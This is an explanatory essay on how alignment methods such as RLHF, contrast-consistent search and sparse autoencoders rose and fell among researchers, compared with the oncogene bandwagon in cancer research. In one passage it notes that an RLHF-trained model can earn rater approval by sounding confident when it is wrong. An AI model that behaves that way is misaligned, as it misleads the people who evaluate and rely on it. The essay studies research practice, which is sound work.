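# Bandwagon, hype-cycle and herding models applied to the adoption of AI alignment methods

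## Which alignment methods rose and fell, and what would count as a bandwagon?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend and how to check whether they do. The problem arises because developers train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to predict the next word in a huge body of text. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, this goal differs from helping a user safely. An alignment method is any technique for narrowing or detecting that gap.

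Some alignment methods have drawn a rush of researchers and then lost favour within a year or two. The sociologist Joan Fujimura described a bandwagon in cancer biology, the consultancy Gartner draws a "hype cycle" for new technologies, economists have models of herding, and philosophers of science have models of scientists competing for credit. Each of these accounts can explain such a rise and fall, but by a different mechanism, so testing them on alignment has to start with what the methods are and when people adopted them.

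### Four methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system towards outputs that people prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in a formula. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. It gives the clips total scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ and estimates the chance that a person prefers clip 1 as $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, so a one-point lead gives a chance of about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the robot's behaviour to raise the predicted score. About an hour of human time was enough. For a chatbot, the raters compare written answers instead of clips.

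Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from the worry that a model may output something false even though its internal activity carries the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, take a question such as "Are cats mammals?", answer one copy "Yes" and another "No", and record the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for each. They subtract the average "Yes" activity and the average "No" activity, so that the two words themselves no longer stand out. Then they fit a simple formula that turns each list into a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", without any answer key. The formula has to minimise

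$$[p^+-(1-p^-)]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small only when at least one of them is near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. CCS assumes that little else inside a model behaves as truth does under negation.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address another obstacle, that single neurons in a network seldom represent single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible reason is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. An SAE is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. It rewrites the neurons'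 activity as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. The paper focuses on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Training penalises errors in reconstructing the original activity and also penalises the total strength of the active features, which keeps most features at zero for any given text. A researcher can then look up which texts activate a feature and guess what it represents.

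A linear probe is much simpler. To test whether a model's internal activity separates favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, a researcher labels some reviews, records the activity for each as a list of numbers, and fits a weight for each position in the list so that the weighted sum is high for favourable reviews and low for unfavourable ones. CCS also produces a weighted sum, but without using labels, and an SAE's dictionary isn't fitted to any particular question. Probes date back to at least 2016 and matter in this history mainly as a baseline that a new method must beat to show that it adds something.

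### Three episodes

The RLHF episode begins in June 2017 with the paper on backflips, which also covered Atari games and simulated robots. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model. Raters preferred the answers of one of the resulting models, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On 30 November that year, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman presented ChatGPT as an "early demo of what's possible" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*). OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post that it had trained the chatbot with RLHF, using nearly the same procedure as in March.

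By July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using RLHF in their chatbots. That month, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) called it the central method for adapting the most advanced language models and discussed its flaws at length. The paper judged some flaws tractable and others fundamental, meaning that any method that fixed them would no longer be a form of RLHF. For instance, people can be misled, so a model can earn approval by sounding confident when it is wrong. RLHF thus rose steeply and drew public criticism, but developers did not abandon it, which makes it a useful contrast to the two methods that did lose favour.

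Burns and colleagues published CCS in December 2022. They reported an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, and described their results as an initial step. Doubts surfaced during 2023. A year after publication, in December, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) challenged the central claim with a proof and experiments. It proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the best possible CCS score. For example, if half the questions end in the word "Banana" and half in "Shed", a probe can output 1 and 0 for every "Shed" pair, and 0 and 1 for every "Banana" pair. This probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but it carries no information about what is true.

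Such a probe might exist without training ever finding it, so Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, ran experiments. When they added one of the two words at random to film reviews, CCS did no better than chance at telling good reviews from bad, and in many runs it distinguished the two words without error. When they used a more natural distraction, adding "Alice thinks it is positive" or its opposite to the prompt, CCS recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's. They concluded that existing methods of this kind were not enough to find what a model knows.

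SAEs lasted somewhat longer. Two papers founded the approach in the autumn of 2023: *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, in September, and a paper by Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, on 4 October. The October paper studied a single-layer toy model. In May 2024 Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The company also briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because the feature for it had been turned up. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was just as committed. An earlier progress update had named scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic science on them as the team's two main goals. In 2024 *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse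 Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, called SAEs "an effective technique" for discovering interpretable features.

Researchers had documented problems with SAEs before anyone moved away from them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review from January 2025, ranked SAEs and their relatives as the most popular tools of their type, then gave pages of limitations. In one example, when researchers replaced part of the internal activity of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. In March 2025, DeepMind's team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) announced in a post that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research" after linear probes had outdone SAEs at a practical task, and speculated that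 the field had over-invested. Seven of the eight people who signed the post had also signed the admiring 2024 paper. The announcement came eighteen months after the first founding paper.

### Bandwagon, hype and herding

These words refer to different things, though writers often use them interchangeably. In Fujimura's definition, a *bandwagon* exists when many people, laboratories and organisations commit resources to one approach to a problem, regardless of whether the approach is good or why they chose it.

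*Hype* means that people expect more of a method than the evidence available at the time supports. If we judged by later evidence, every method that failed would count as hyped, including those that were sensible bets.

A researcher *herds* when she chooses a method because others chose it, either because she takes their choice as information about its quality or because agreeing with them brings rewards. The test is whether she would have chosen a different method if the others had, with the published results unchanged.

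RLHF in 2023 comes close to a pure bandwagon. The largest developers had all committed to it, even though OpenAI had acknowledged in ChatGPT's launch post that the model wrote plausible nonsense and answered differently when a user rephrased the question. Expectations may have been high in the press, but the faults were on record among the people doing the work. The spread of RLHF doesn't require imitation either. A company that read the comparison between the 1.3-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models had a commercial reason to try the method whatever its rivals did. Some copying probably happened, but the commitments would look much the same without it.

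On the day it was published, CCS was hyped but had no bandwagon, because there were no earlier users for anyone to follow. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth were likely to pass their consistency test. That claim was stronger than anyone could have supported even in December 2022, since the refutation needed no new data. The proof consists of substituting the "Banana" probe into the formula, which makes the terms cancel. This is a mild case of hype, because the paper described its results modestly.

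Herding without hype or a bandwagon is easiest to see when a method is losing favor. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an interpretability researcher describes meeting people who say that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't work and imply that he should do something else, which he considers an overcorrection. A student who dropped SAEs on such advice alone, without looking at any results, would be herding. Neither hype nor a bandwagon would be involved, because by then expectations were falling and fewer researchers were working on SAEs.

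The number of people working on SAEs in 2024 doesn't show why they chose to. DeepMind's remark about over-investment compares that number with the value of the work and doesn't address motives. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped* attributes much of the popularity to the charisma of Neel Nanda, who is on DeepMind's team, and to the many young researchers he mentored. This is suggestive, but it is the impression of one person, who says he did not follow the peak while it was happening.

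### Attention, use and confidence

The word "fall" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to *attention* (how much people write about a method), *use* (how much they apply it) or *confidence* (how well they think it works). Confidence in SAEs fell in early 2025, at least at one leading laboratory, but attention continued. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 SAE studies in October 2026. That cumulative total doesn't show whether the literature was growing or shrinking, but new papers were still appearing that year, including, in January, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) and, in April, *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), which proposed a new way to train SAEs.

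Paper counts also include criticism, so a method's count can peak when confidence in it is lowest. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known in advance and found that they recovered 9% of those features. The paper adds to the count of SAE papers but gives readers a reason to trust SAEs less. Similarly, seven months after the critique of CCS, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to stop the method from picking up the wrong feature. That paper also adds to the count for CCS, though it presupposes that the original method is broken.

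A method can stay in use after expectations for it fall, because people compare it with the available alternatives rather than with their earlier hopes. Smith and colleagues stopped expecting SAEs to transform their field, but they kept SAEs in their toolkit and reported in the same post that SAEs had helped them find formatting quirks in their training data. RLHF is a larger example. Casper and colleagues describe faults in RLHF that no improvement within the method can fully remove, yet every major developer was using it. Without an established replacement, a developer with a product to release has little choice but to use it.

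Confidence in a method also has to be about a specific claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish whether a feature has a clear meaning, whether it reflects the computation the model performs, and whether it helps with a task. A feature can be useful for steering a model even when the explanation attached to it is wrong. So two researchers may disagree about whether SAEs "work" even though they agree on every result.

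### The explanation to beat

Before anyone reaches for sociology, there is a dull account of all three episodes: researchers respond, each on their own, to good news and later to bad news. Call it the null explanation. Let $R_t$ stand for the results published by time $t$, and $N_t$ for the number of people already working on a method. Researcher $i$ takes the method up when

$$E_i[V \mid R_t] > v_i,$$

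where $V$ is the value of working on it, $E_i$ is her own estimate given the results, and $v_i$ is the value of her next-best project. $N_t$ does not appear. Since everyone reads the same results, one impressive paper can push many people over their thresholds in the same month, and one damaging paper can bring them back. The outcome is a crowd that gathers and disperses although nobody has copied anybody. It follows that a curve with a peak in it is no evidence against the null, however steep the curve.

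There is considerable evidence for the null hypothesis that researchers judged these methods independently. A proof that a reader can check in a few minutes removed the rationale for CCS, which explains the loss of interest without herding. Some researchers changed their minds about SAEs because of their own experiments. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes promising results that disappeared each time the team built a stronger baseline. The team was disappointed, since they had wanted SAEs to win. In a public exchange with Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, Nanda attributed his own change of view to many results together, not just the comparison with probes. Marks thought the comparison was weaker evidence about SAEs than DeepMind's team supposed. Their disagreement about the same evidence is an example of independent judgement.

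Other facts fit the null less well. It assumes that bad news reaches people about as readily as good news does. Yet in February 2025, with the SAE boom well into its second year, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) still noted how few negative results there were on practical tasks. Either SAEs had been passing their tests or few people had run and published demanding ones, and the paper's own results make the first explanation hard to believe. "Independently" is also a strong word in a field where Rohin Shah of DeepMind co-authored the critique of CCS, the 2024 paper praising SAEs and the post that deprioritized them.

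Rejecting the null in favour of a rival model requires evidence that $N_t$ affected people's choices with $R_t$ held fixed. This could be evidence that people with the same results chose differently depending on what others were doing, or that they changed methods before any new results could have prompted them to. Shared software complicates the test. Early adopters publish code and trained SAEs that make the next project easier, so a newcomer has a good reason to choose the same method even if she gives their judgement no weight.

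## How did oncogene research become a bandwagon in cancer biology?

Early adopters who share their tools make it easier for others to follow, whatever those others think of their judgement. Joan Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), used this mechanism to explain how one theory spread through American cancer research. According to the theory, cancer arises from genes in normal cells called "proto-oncogenes". When altered, a proto-oncogene can become an oncogene, which drives the cell to multiply without control. Only a few researchers were pursuing this idea in the late 1970s, but by 1987 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, was funding 648 oncogene projects.

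Fujimura collected her material up to 1986. She interviewed scientists, technicians, students, administrators of research institutes and funding bodies, and managers at a biotechnology company. She also observed university and industrial laboratories, took part in tumour biology courses, and read journals, laboratory manuals and suppliers' catalogues. She treated science as work. A laboratory that takes up a new theory has to retrain staff, buy equipment and persuade a sponsor, so she wanted to know why people who had spent years on other approaches would switch.

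She divides the history into seven stages: cancer research before the 1970s, the invention of recombinant DNA techniques, their standardisation, the oncogene theory, the marketing of the theory and techniques together, their adoption by other groups, and a snowball effect.

### Tools that outsiders could use

Cancer is a name for more than a hundred diseases that share uncontrolled cell growth. Before the mid-1970s, specialists in hormones, immunity, chemicals, radiation, heredity and viruses each studied it with their own methods. Molecular biologists played little part because their techniques worked on simple organisms such as bacteria, and nobody could test a theory of human cancer at the level of DNA.

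That began to change in 1973, when molecular biologists joined DNA from a bacterium to DNA from a more complex organism. By 1977 they could copy a chosen gene by growing it inside bacteria, and they could read its sequence faster. But these methods still required a specialist.

Standardisation removed much of the need for skill. Fujimura gives the example of separating DNA fragments by size, which once took "golden hands" and a centrifuge. Few laboratories attempted it until suppliers sold equipment for electrophoresis, a simpler procedure, and then such experiments became common. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published a manual of recipes for gene cloning in 1982. Researchers could order enzymes by post, along with DNA probes, pieces of DNA that locate a matching gene by sticking to it. The first automatic DNA synthesiser came out in 1981, and seven more reliable models were on sale by 1984.

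In a Nobel Prize speech that Fujimura quotes, Walter Gilbert described giving his new sequencing method to a student who had never sequenced DNA. The student sequenced about 1,000 letters of a DNA molecule in seven months and the rest in another six. By 1986, machines were doing work that had once made up a doctoral thesis.

Fujimura uses no equations, but her argument amounts to adding a cost to the null explanation, in which researchers respond independently to published results. Researcher $i$ now adopts a method when

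$$E_i[V \mid R_t]-c_i(N_t)>v_i.$$

The new term $c_i(N_t)$ is her cost of switching; the other terms are as before. The cost falls as the number of users $N_t$ grows, because users write manuals and give suppliers a reason to sell ready-made materials. Suppose she values oncogene work at 10 and her current project at 7. She stays if switching costs 5, but moves if kits and manuals cut the cost to 2, even though she has learned nothing new about cancer. She follows others because they have made switching easier, not because she trusts their opinion or wants their approval.

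### From curing cancer to sequencing a gene

The oncogene theory gave newcomers a use for the cheap tools, and it came out of two lines of research. Tumour virologists, who studied viruses that cause cancer in animals, reported that normal cells contain a class of genes that can make the cells cancerous. Molecular biologists, among them Robert Weinberg, were looking for the genes behind human tumours that no virus had caused. In 1983 Weinberg and his colleagues claimed that both groups had found the same class of genes.

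Proponents then argued that chemicals, radiation, hormones and viruses might all cause cancer through these genes. Fujimura calls this a "one-size-fits-all" explanation. Its breadth helped recruit researchers, since a specialist in almost any cause of cancer could connect her existing work to it.

Fujimura calls the combination of theory and tools a standardised package. Researchers used the tools to isolate and read a gene, and the theory to choose which gene to study and interpret what they found. This package gave them *doable problems*. A problem is doable only if the available techniques can answer it, the laboratory has the staff and equipment or can get them fairly easily, and the answer will satisfy someone who matters, such as a funder or a journal.

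One senior investigator, who had spent his career studying how radiation makes cells cancerous, sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn recombinant DNA methods. This let him continue his work on radiation with new experiments, testing whether it mutates proto-oncogenes or moves them to a new place in the genome. A researcher in an oncogene laboratory described his work as identifying a protein involved in cancer, cloning its gene, and then sequencing the gene. He conceded that this might not solve the cancer problem, but said it would yield some information and he could always find money for it.

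The theory's supporters promoted the package energetically. In a 1983 review article, J. Michael Bishop, a leading tumour virologist, set out research questions linking oncogenes to evolution, normal growth, inherited disease and epidemiology. An annual oncogene conference began in 1984. One laboratory received so many requests for its DNA probes that a technician made and posted them full-time until the laboratory handed its stocks to a non-profit supplier. One of Fujimura's interviewees said that a promotional talk at a conference of cell biologists awed most of the audience, who couldn't judge the difficulties in the data. Those listeners could easily have taken up the research without being able to assess it.

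### What each group gained

Tumour virologists were under pressure to change direction. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of NIH that funds cancer research, had funded them heavily since 1964 on the premise that viruses cause many human cancers. The viral genes they studied caused cancer in laboratory animals and cell cultures, but nobody had traced a naturally occurring tumour to one. A review committee sharply criticised the programme in 1974, and the NCI broke it up in 1980. Virologists could keep using much of their expertise by studying the related genes in normal human cells, and they could also answer the complaint that their work had little to do with people.

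For molecular biologists the package was a way into cancer research, where the NCI alone had a budget of $1.2 billion in 1984.

The NCI's leaders had to defend the virus programme, which had cost almost $1 billion. Vincent DeVita, the NCI's director, wrote in 1984 that the knowledge the programme had produced would by itself justify everything the government had spent on its national cancer programme since 1971. The word "oncogene" probably helped him. As *Kirsten Ras oncogene* recounts, two NCI researchers had proposed an "oncogene theory" in 1969, in which the cancer-causing gene was part of a virus that animals inherit from their parents. The later theory no longer included the virus but still used the word. DeVita also told Fujimura that members of Congress would fall asleep if he explained molecular genetics, but they paid attention when he told them that they carried genes that could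 give them cancer.

Oncogene research gave students and young researchers quick results, grants and skills that employers wanted. Most oncogene researchers published between two and fifteen articles a year. One graduate student switched from immunology after his professor pointed out where the funding was. The student reasoned that he could always change later. A senior investigator thought this was bad for science. He said that new assistant professors need preliminary data to win a grant and a grant to keep their jobs, so they avoid the fundamental problems and add a little piece to a "well-plowed field".

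Companies had two ways to profit from oncogene research. Drug companies such as Hoffmann-La Roche invested early so as not to be left behind if it led to a product. Suppliers could make money sooner by selling to researchers. Stephen Turner, who founded Oncor to sell oncogene materials, admitted that no clear link to clinical use existed yet and that he was gambling on one. But Oncor could sell to researchers whether or not the theory ever helped a patient, and its products made it easier for other laboratories to take up oncogene research.

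### The snowball

By 1984, in Fujimura's account, people were joining the oncogene bandwagon mainly because others already had. Earlier joiners had created grants, university posts, training and a supply industry, and these drew in the next group. For many newcomers, she writes, the choice did not depend on whether the research would lead to a cure.

Fujimura reports that NIH listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 projects worth $103.2 million in 1987, so spending roughly doubled every year. Some of that growth may reflect people learning to use a new label, because NIH only created the category in 1983. Spending on "genetic manipulation" in cancer research, an older and broader category, grew more slowly but still fast, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987, or about 28% a year. The categories were also imprecise. DeVita told Fujimura that the NCI had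 spent $198 million on molecular genetics in 1984, and that this included people who were looking for something other than oncogenes.

Some of this money came at the expense of other research. *Nature* reported in 1983 that the NCI had cut chemotherapy research by about 30% over six years. DeVita said the reasons were scientific, since some of the work was no longer necessary, but added that something had to be cut if oncogene research grew while the overall budget did not. Oncogene research alone is unlikely to explain the cut, which began around 1977, because the whole category received only $5.5 million even in 1983. The wider turn to molecular biology, which Fujimura dates from 1978, is a more plausible cause.

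Her evidence for the snowball effect is mostly about incentives. The student who followed the funding was herding for reward, since the money was there because of other people's commitments. She does not show that researchers took the theory's popularity as a sign that it was true. The awed cell biologists are her closest example, but she doesn't report what they did next.

### Tools or results?

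The null explanation also fits here, because promising findings about oncogenes arrived in the same years as the tools. *Cancer research and the mainstream of biology* (Maimets, 2025) lists the main discoveries. In 1976 researchers found that a cancer gene carried by a virus had a counterpart in normal cells. In 1979 and 1980 they made normal cells cancerous by transferring a single gene. In 1982 they showed that changing one letter in a gene called *RAS* could have the same effect. Recombinant DNA became routine around 1980, and the cloning manual appeared in 1982. A researcher who joined in 1983 could have been responding to the discoveries or to the tools, and the timing alone cannot separate the two because the tools had helped to produce the discoveries.

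A comparison might show whether the package of theory and method matters in its own right. If it does, equally promising theories without routine tools should have spread more slowly. Fujimura studied one case and chose one that had spread, so she had no failed package to compare it with. In a footnote, she called it "an empirical question" whether such packages matter as much in other bandwagons, suggested that other combinations might have the same effect, and asked for comparative studies.

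The virus programme attracted heavy funding years before recombinant DNA existed, but it may have had a package of its own, so it is not necessarily a counterexample. In *Cancer Genes*, Peter Vogt (2026), who co-authored the 1976 discovery, describes a 1958 test in which a tumour virus produces visible clusters of altered cells in a dish. He calls the test rapid, reliable and simple, and says it became the backbone of the early field.

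Fujimura, who expanded her study into the book *Crafting Science* in 1996, may also have underrated evidence from outside the laboratory. Sturdy (2021), in *Local mutations*, objects that accounts of this kind barely mention clinical medicine, and cites research showing that clinicians made vital contributions to oncogene theory by linking certain cancers to visible damage in patients' chromosomes. *Review of Joan M. Fujimura, Crafting Science* (1999) called the book "bloodless" for leaving out the patients. This complaint is partly moral, but it also bears on her explanation of the bandwagon. If doctors were finding in their patients what the theory predicted, outsiders had a better reason to believe it than a study of laboratories would suggest.

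### Was the bandwagon right?

By Fujimura's definition, a bandwagon can form around a good or a bad approach. Supporters of this one differed widely in how much they promised, and the most ambitious hoped, wrongly, that a single mechanism would lead to a common cure. Weinberg wrote in 2014, in a passage Maimets quotes, that for a moment in 1982 there had been an "illusion" that cancer was as simple as one wrong letter in three billion. Sequencing later found so many mutations, varying so much between patients and even within one tumour, that researchers struggled to tell which ones caused cancer.

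A more modest claim, that particular altered genes drive particular cancers and that drugs could target them, has held up. Vogt traces the breast cancer drug Herceptin to a virus that gives chickens leukaemia. The virus carries a gene related to a human growth-factor receptor, and researchers later found another member of the same family, HER2. Many breast cancers have extra copies of the HER2 gene, and its protein sits on the surface of the cell, where an antibody can reach it. Gleevec, which blocks the product of a fused gene in one form of leukaemia, produces long remissions.

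Drugs against other targets took far longer. In August 2026, 44 years after the discovery of the one-letter change in *RAS*, the US FDA approved the RAS inhibitor daraxonrasib for the most common form of pancreatic cancer. Patients who took it lived for a median of 13.2 months, compared with 6.7 months on chemotherapy, according to CBS News' *FDA approves new pancreatic cancer drug that could extend patients' lives*. There is still no approved small-molecule drug against MYC, an oncogene that Vogt describes as a driving force in most human cancers.

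Maimets is much less impressed, arguing that fifty years of research on mutations have brought no major breakthrough in treatment and that the causes of cancer lie more in how cells develop and communicate. He also quotes the biologist John Cairns, who observed that theories of cancer follow whichever branch of biology is fashionable. Yet he also reports that the share of American patients who survive five years rose from half in 1971 to two-thirds fifty years later. That rise doesn't settle the matter, since it reflects every improvement in detection and care as well as oncogene drugs, but the drugs Vogt describes are hard to reconcile with Maimets's claim that there has been no major breakthrough.

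Even if oncogene research was the right direction, too many researchers may have taken it up. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, the largest American centre devoted to cancer, switched its emphasis from immunology to molecular biology, and nobody can know what its immunologists would have found if it hadn't.

Physics has had similar cases. Peebles (2024), in *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, recalls that physicists accepted Einstein's general theory of relativity for decades on little evidence, largely because leading theorists found it elegant. It has since passed demanding tests. So has quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks, which the sociologist Andrew Pickering had described in 1984 as closing off alternatives too soon. But in the 1990s, most cosmologists assumed that the cosmological constant, a term in Einstein's equations that can speed up the expansion of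 the universe, was negligible. Peebles was one of a few who objected that the universe contained too little matter for that picture, and by the end of the decade better measurements had proved the majority wrong. He advises paying attention to fashions but being wary of them, because a community can be perceptive or mistaken.

Oncogene research shows that a method can become more popular than the evidence justifies and still work. In 1984, the journal *Science* was still calling the evidence that oncogenes cause human cancer circumstantial. Relativistic cosmology followed the same pattern. Peebles says its critics were right that its popularity exceeded the evidence before 2000, even though the theory turned out to be a good one.

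### Four predictions

Fujimura explained the oncogene bandwagon after it had happened, but her account implies four things that researchers could check in other cases, such as the spread of sparse autoencoders.

1. Growth follows the standardising of tools. Newcomers, especially from other specialities, should arrive after manuals and ready-made materials do, and not straight after the founding discovery. The order matters more than the interval, which was about a decade for oncogenes and could be far shorter where an experiment takes days. The informative cases are those in which good results and easy tools arrived at different times.

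2. Newcomers cite speed and careers. Asked why they chose the method, they should talk about quick publications, funding and jobs at least as much as about its chance of solving the field's main problem. If most of them point to particular results that convinced them, the null explanation gains.

3. Funders use the method to justify past spending. It is not enough for a funder to praise a method it supports. It should present the method as the return on an earlier programme that had drawn criticism, as DeVita did with the virus programme.

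4. Late joiners join because others have. Their reasons should differ from those of early joiners even when both have seen the same results and have the same tools and funding available. Fujimura's own evidence is weakest on this point, because by 1984 the late joiners in her study had better tools and more money than the pioneers as well as more company.

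## Did sparse autoencoders spread as a package of theory and tools?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave researchers a theory of how language models store concepts and, within weeks, free software for finding those concepts. Fujimura thought that a similar package of theory and tools drew outsiders into oncogene research. If SAEs spread the same way, the evidence should show that newcomers arrived after the software was released and talked about speed and careers. It should also show that funders used SAEs to defend earlier spending and that late joiners came because others had.

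### Directions that overlap

The theory is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A layer of 512 neurons can keep at most 512 concepts completely separate, because it has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. With overlap, it can fit more. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart. When one concept is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, which the network can discard because it is negative. When two concepts are active together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Overlap therefore does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once, which is plausible for language because any one sentence involves few of the concepts a model represents.

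An SAE tries to recover these directions. If $x$ is the layer's activity, $\hat{x}$ the SAE's reconstruction of it and $f_i\ge 0$ the strength of feature $i$, then in the basic version that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the training objective penalizes the use of features. The objective is not specific to one model or topic. A researcher who studies arithmetic and another who studies jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) can work from the same dictionary, much as specialists in radiation and in hormones could both take up proto-oncogenes.

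### From scrappy code to 30 million features

Two teams, one of them at Anthropic, arrived at the method separately in 2023. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by a member of the other team, credits both efforts to an earlier interim report by Lee Sharkey and two co-authors. The writer wasn't sure how directly that report had influenced Anthropic.

Bricken and colleagues published their October 2023 paper with a web page for browsing its features. Neel Nanda soon published *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, with trained SAEs, a tutorial and training code he called scrappy. In December, Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller released a training library and a set of dictionaries for a 70-million-parameter model in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*.

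SAELens, another library, was explicitly meant for beginners. Its early project page, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, says the library's main value would come from letting people train SAEs "with relatively little expertise". Loading an SAE that someone else had trained took little more than one line of code.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, began hosting SAE features in March 2024. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, had started it the previous summer as a reference work on single neurons. It included a role-playing game whose players wrote over 10,000 explanations of what neurons responded to (Lin 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Lin dropped the game and relaunched the site with Joseph Bloom, the creator of SAELens, with pages for more than 600,000 features. Each page shows texts that activate a feature and lets visitors try their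 own. Lin and Bloom compared the site to the shared databases of modern biology, and they directed people who wanted to learn the method to ARENA and MATS, two training programmes for alignment researchers.

These tools worked best on small models, because training a full set of dictionaries for a large one was too expensive for most people outside industry. In August 2024, Google DeepMind removed much of that obstacle. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. They contained more than 30 million features. Training them took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and anyone could download them for free.

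### A project for $1.20

By January 2025, developing a new kind of SAE could take very little code, time or money. In *Adam Karvonen's Shortform*, Karvonen recommended Marks and Mueller's library, which he helped to maintain, and estimated that a new design needed one file of about 350 lines. Training six SAEs on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters took about six hours on a consumer graphics card and cost roughly $1.20.

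Many projects changed the rule that decides which features stay active. The penalty in the basic formula reduces the strength of active features as well as their number, which distorts the measured strengths. A TopK SAE instead keeps the $K$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets the feature to zero when its strength is below that threshold.

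The researcher would train the new design at several levels of sparsity, do the same with an older design, and plot a curve for each. One axis showed the average number of active features. The other showed how much information the reconstruction lost, either as squared error or as the damage to the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activity. A common version of the second measure is

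$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H_0$ its loss with the activity set to zero, and $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction. If these are 2, 10 and 2.4, the SAE recovers 95% of what the layer contributes. A design that recovered more with the same number of active features counted as an improvement.

Some of the changes were tiny. In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had tried several of Anthropic's suggestions for training SAEs and adopted only one, a new default for an optimiser setting, which sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. The team also described a forthcoming design as "a moderate Pareto-improvement", meaning that it improved one measure without worsening the other.

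This problem was doable by all of Fujimura's criteria because the technique gave an answer, a student could afford it, and other researchers accepted the answer as progress. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) observed in *SAEBench* that papers proposing new designs typically used this trade-off as their main evaluation, while their interpretability results were often secondary or inconclusive.

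### How the score could improve without the method

Karvonen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the score by imagining an SAE with an unlimited dictionary that uses one feature at a time. It could have a separate entry for every state the model might be in, and so reconstruct each state perfectly. Nobody would learn anything from it, because each entry would stand for a whole state instead of a part that many states share.

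Real SAEs have a milder form of this problem, called feature absorption. A text about pigs should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. The SAE can activate just the "pig" feature if it adds the mammal direction to it and reserves "mammal" for other mammals. The reconstruction is equally good with fewer active features, so the curve improves. But anyone who uses the "mammal" feature to find mammals will miss the pigs, and has no easy way to discover which other animals are missing.

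Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it had a slightly better curve than its rivals, but human raters found little difference in how interpretable the features were across JumpReLU, TopK and another recent design. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together in nested dictionaries, did worse than TopK on the old curve but best on five of the eight SAEBench measures.

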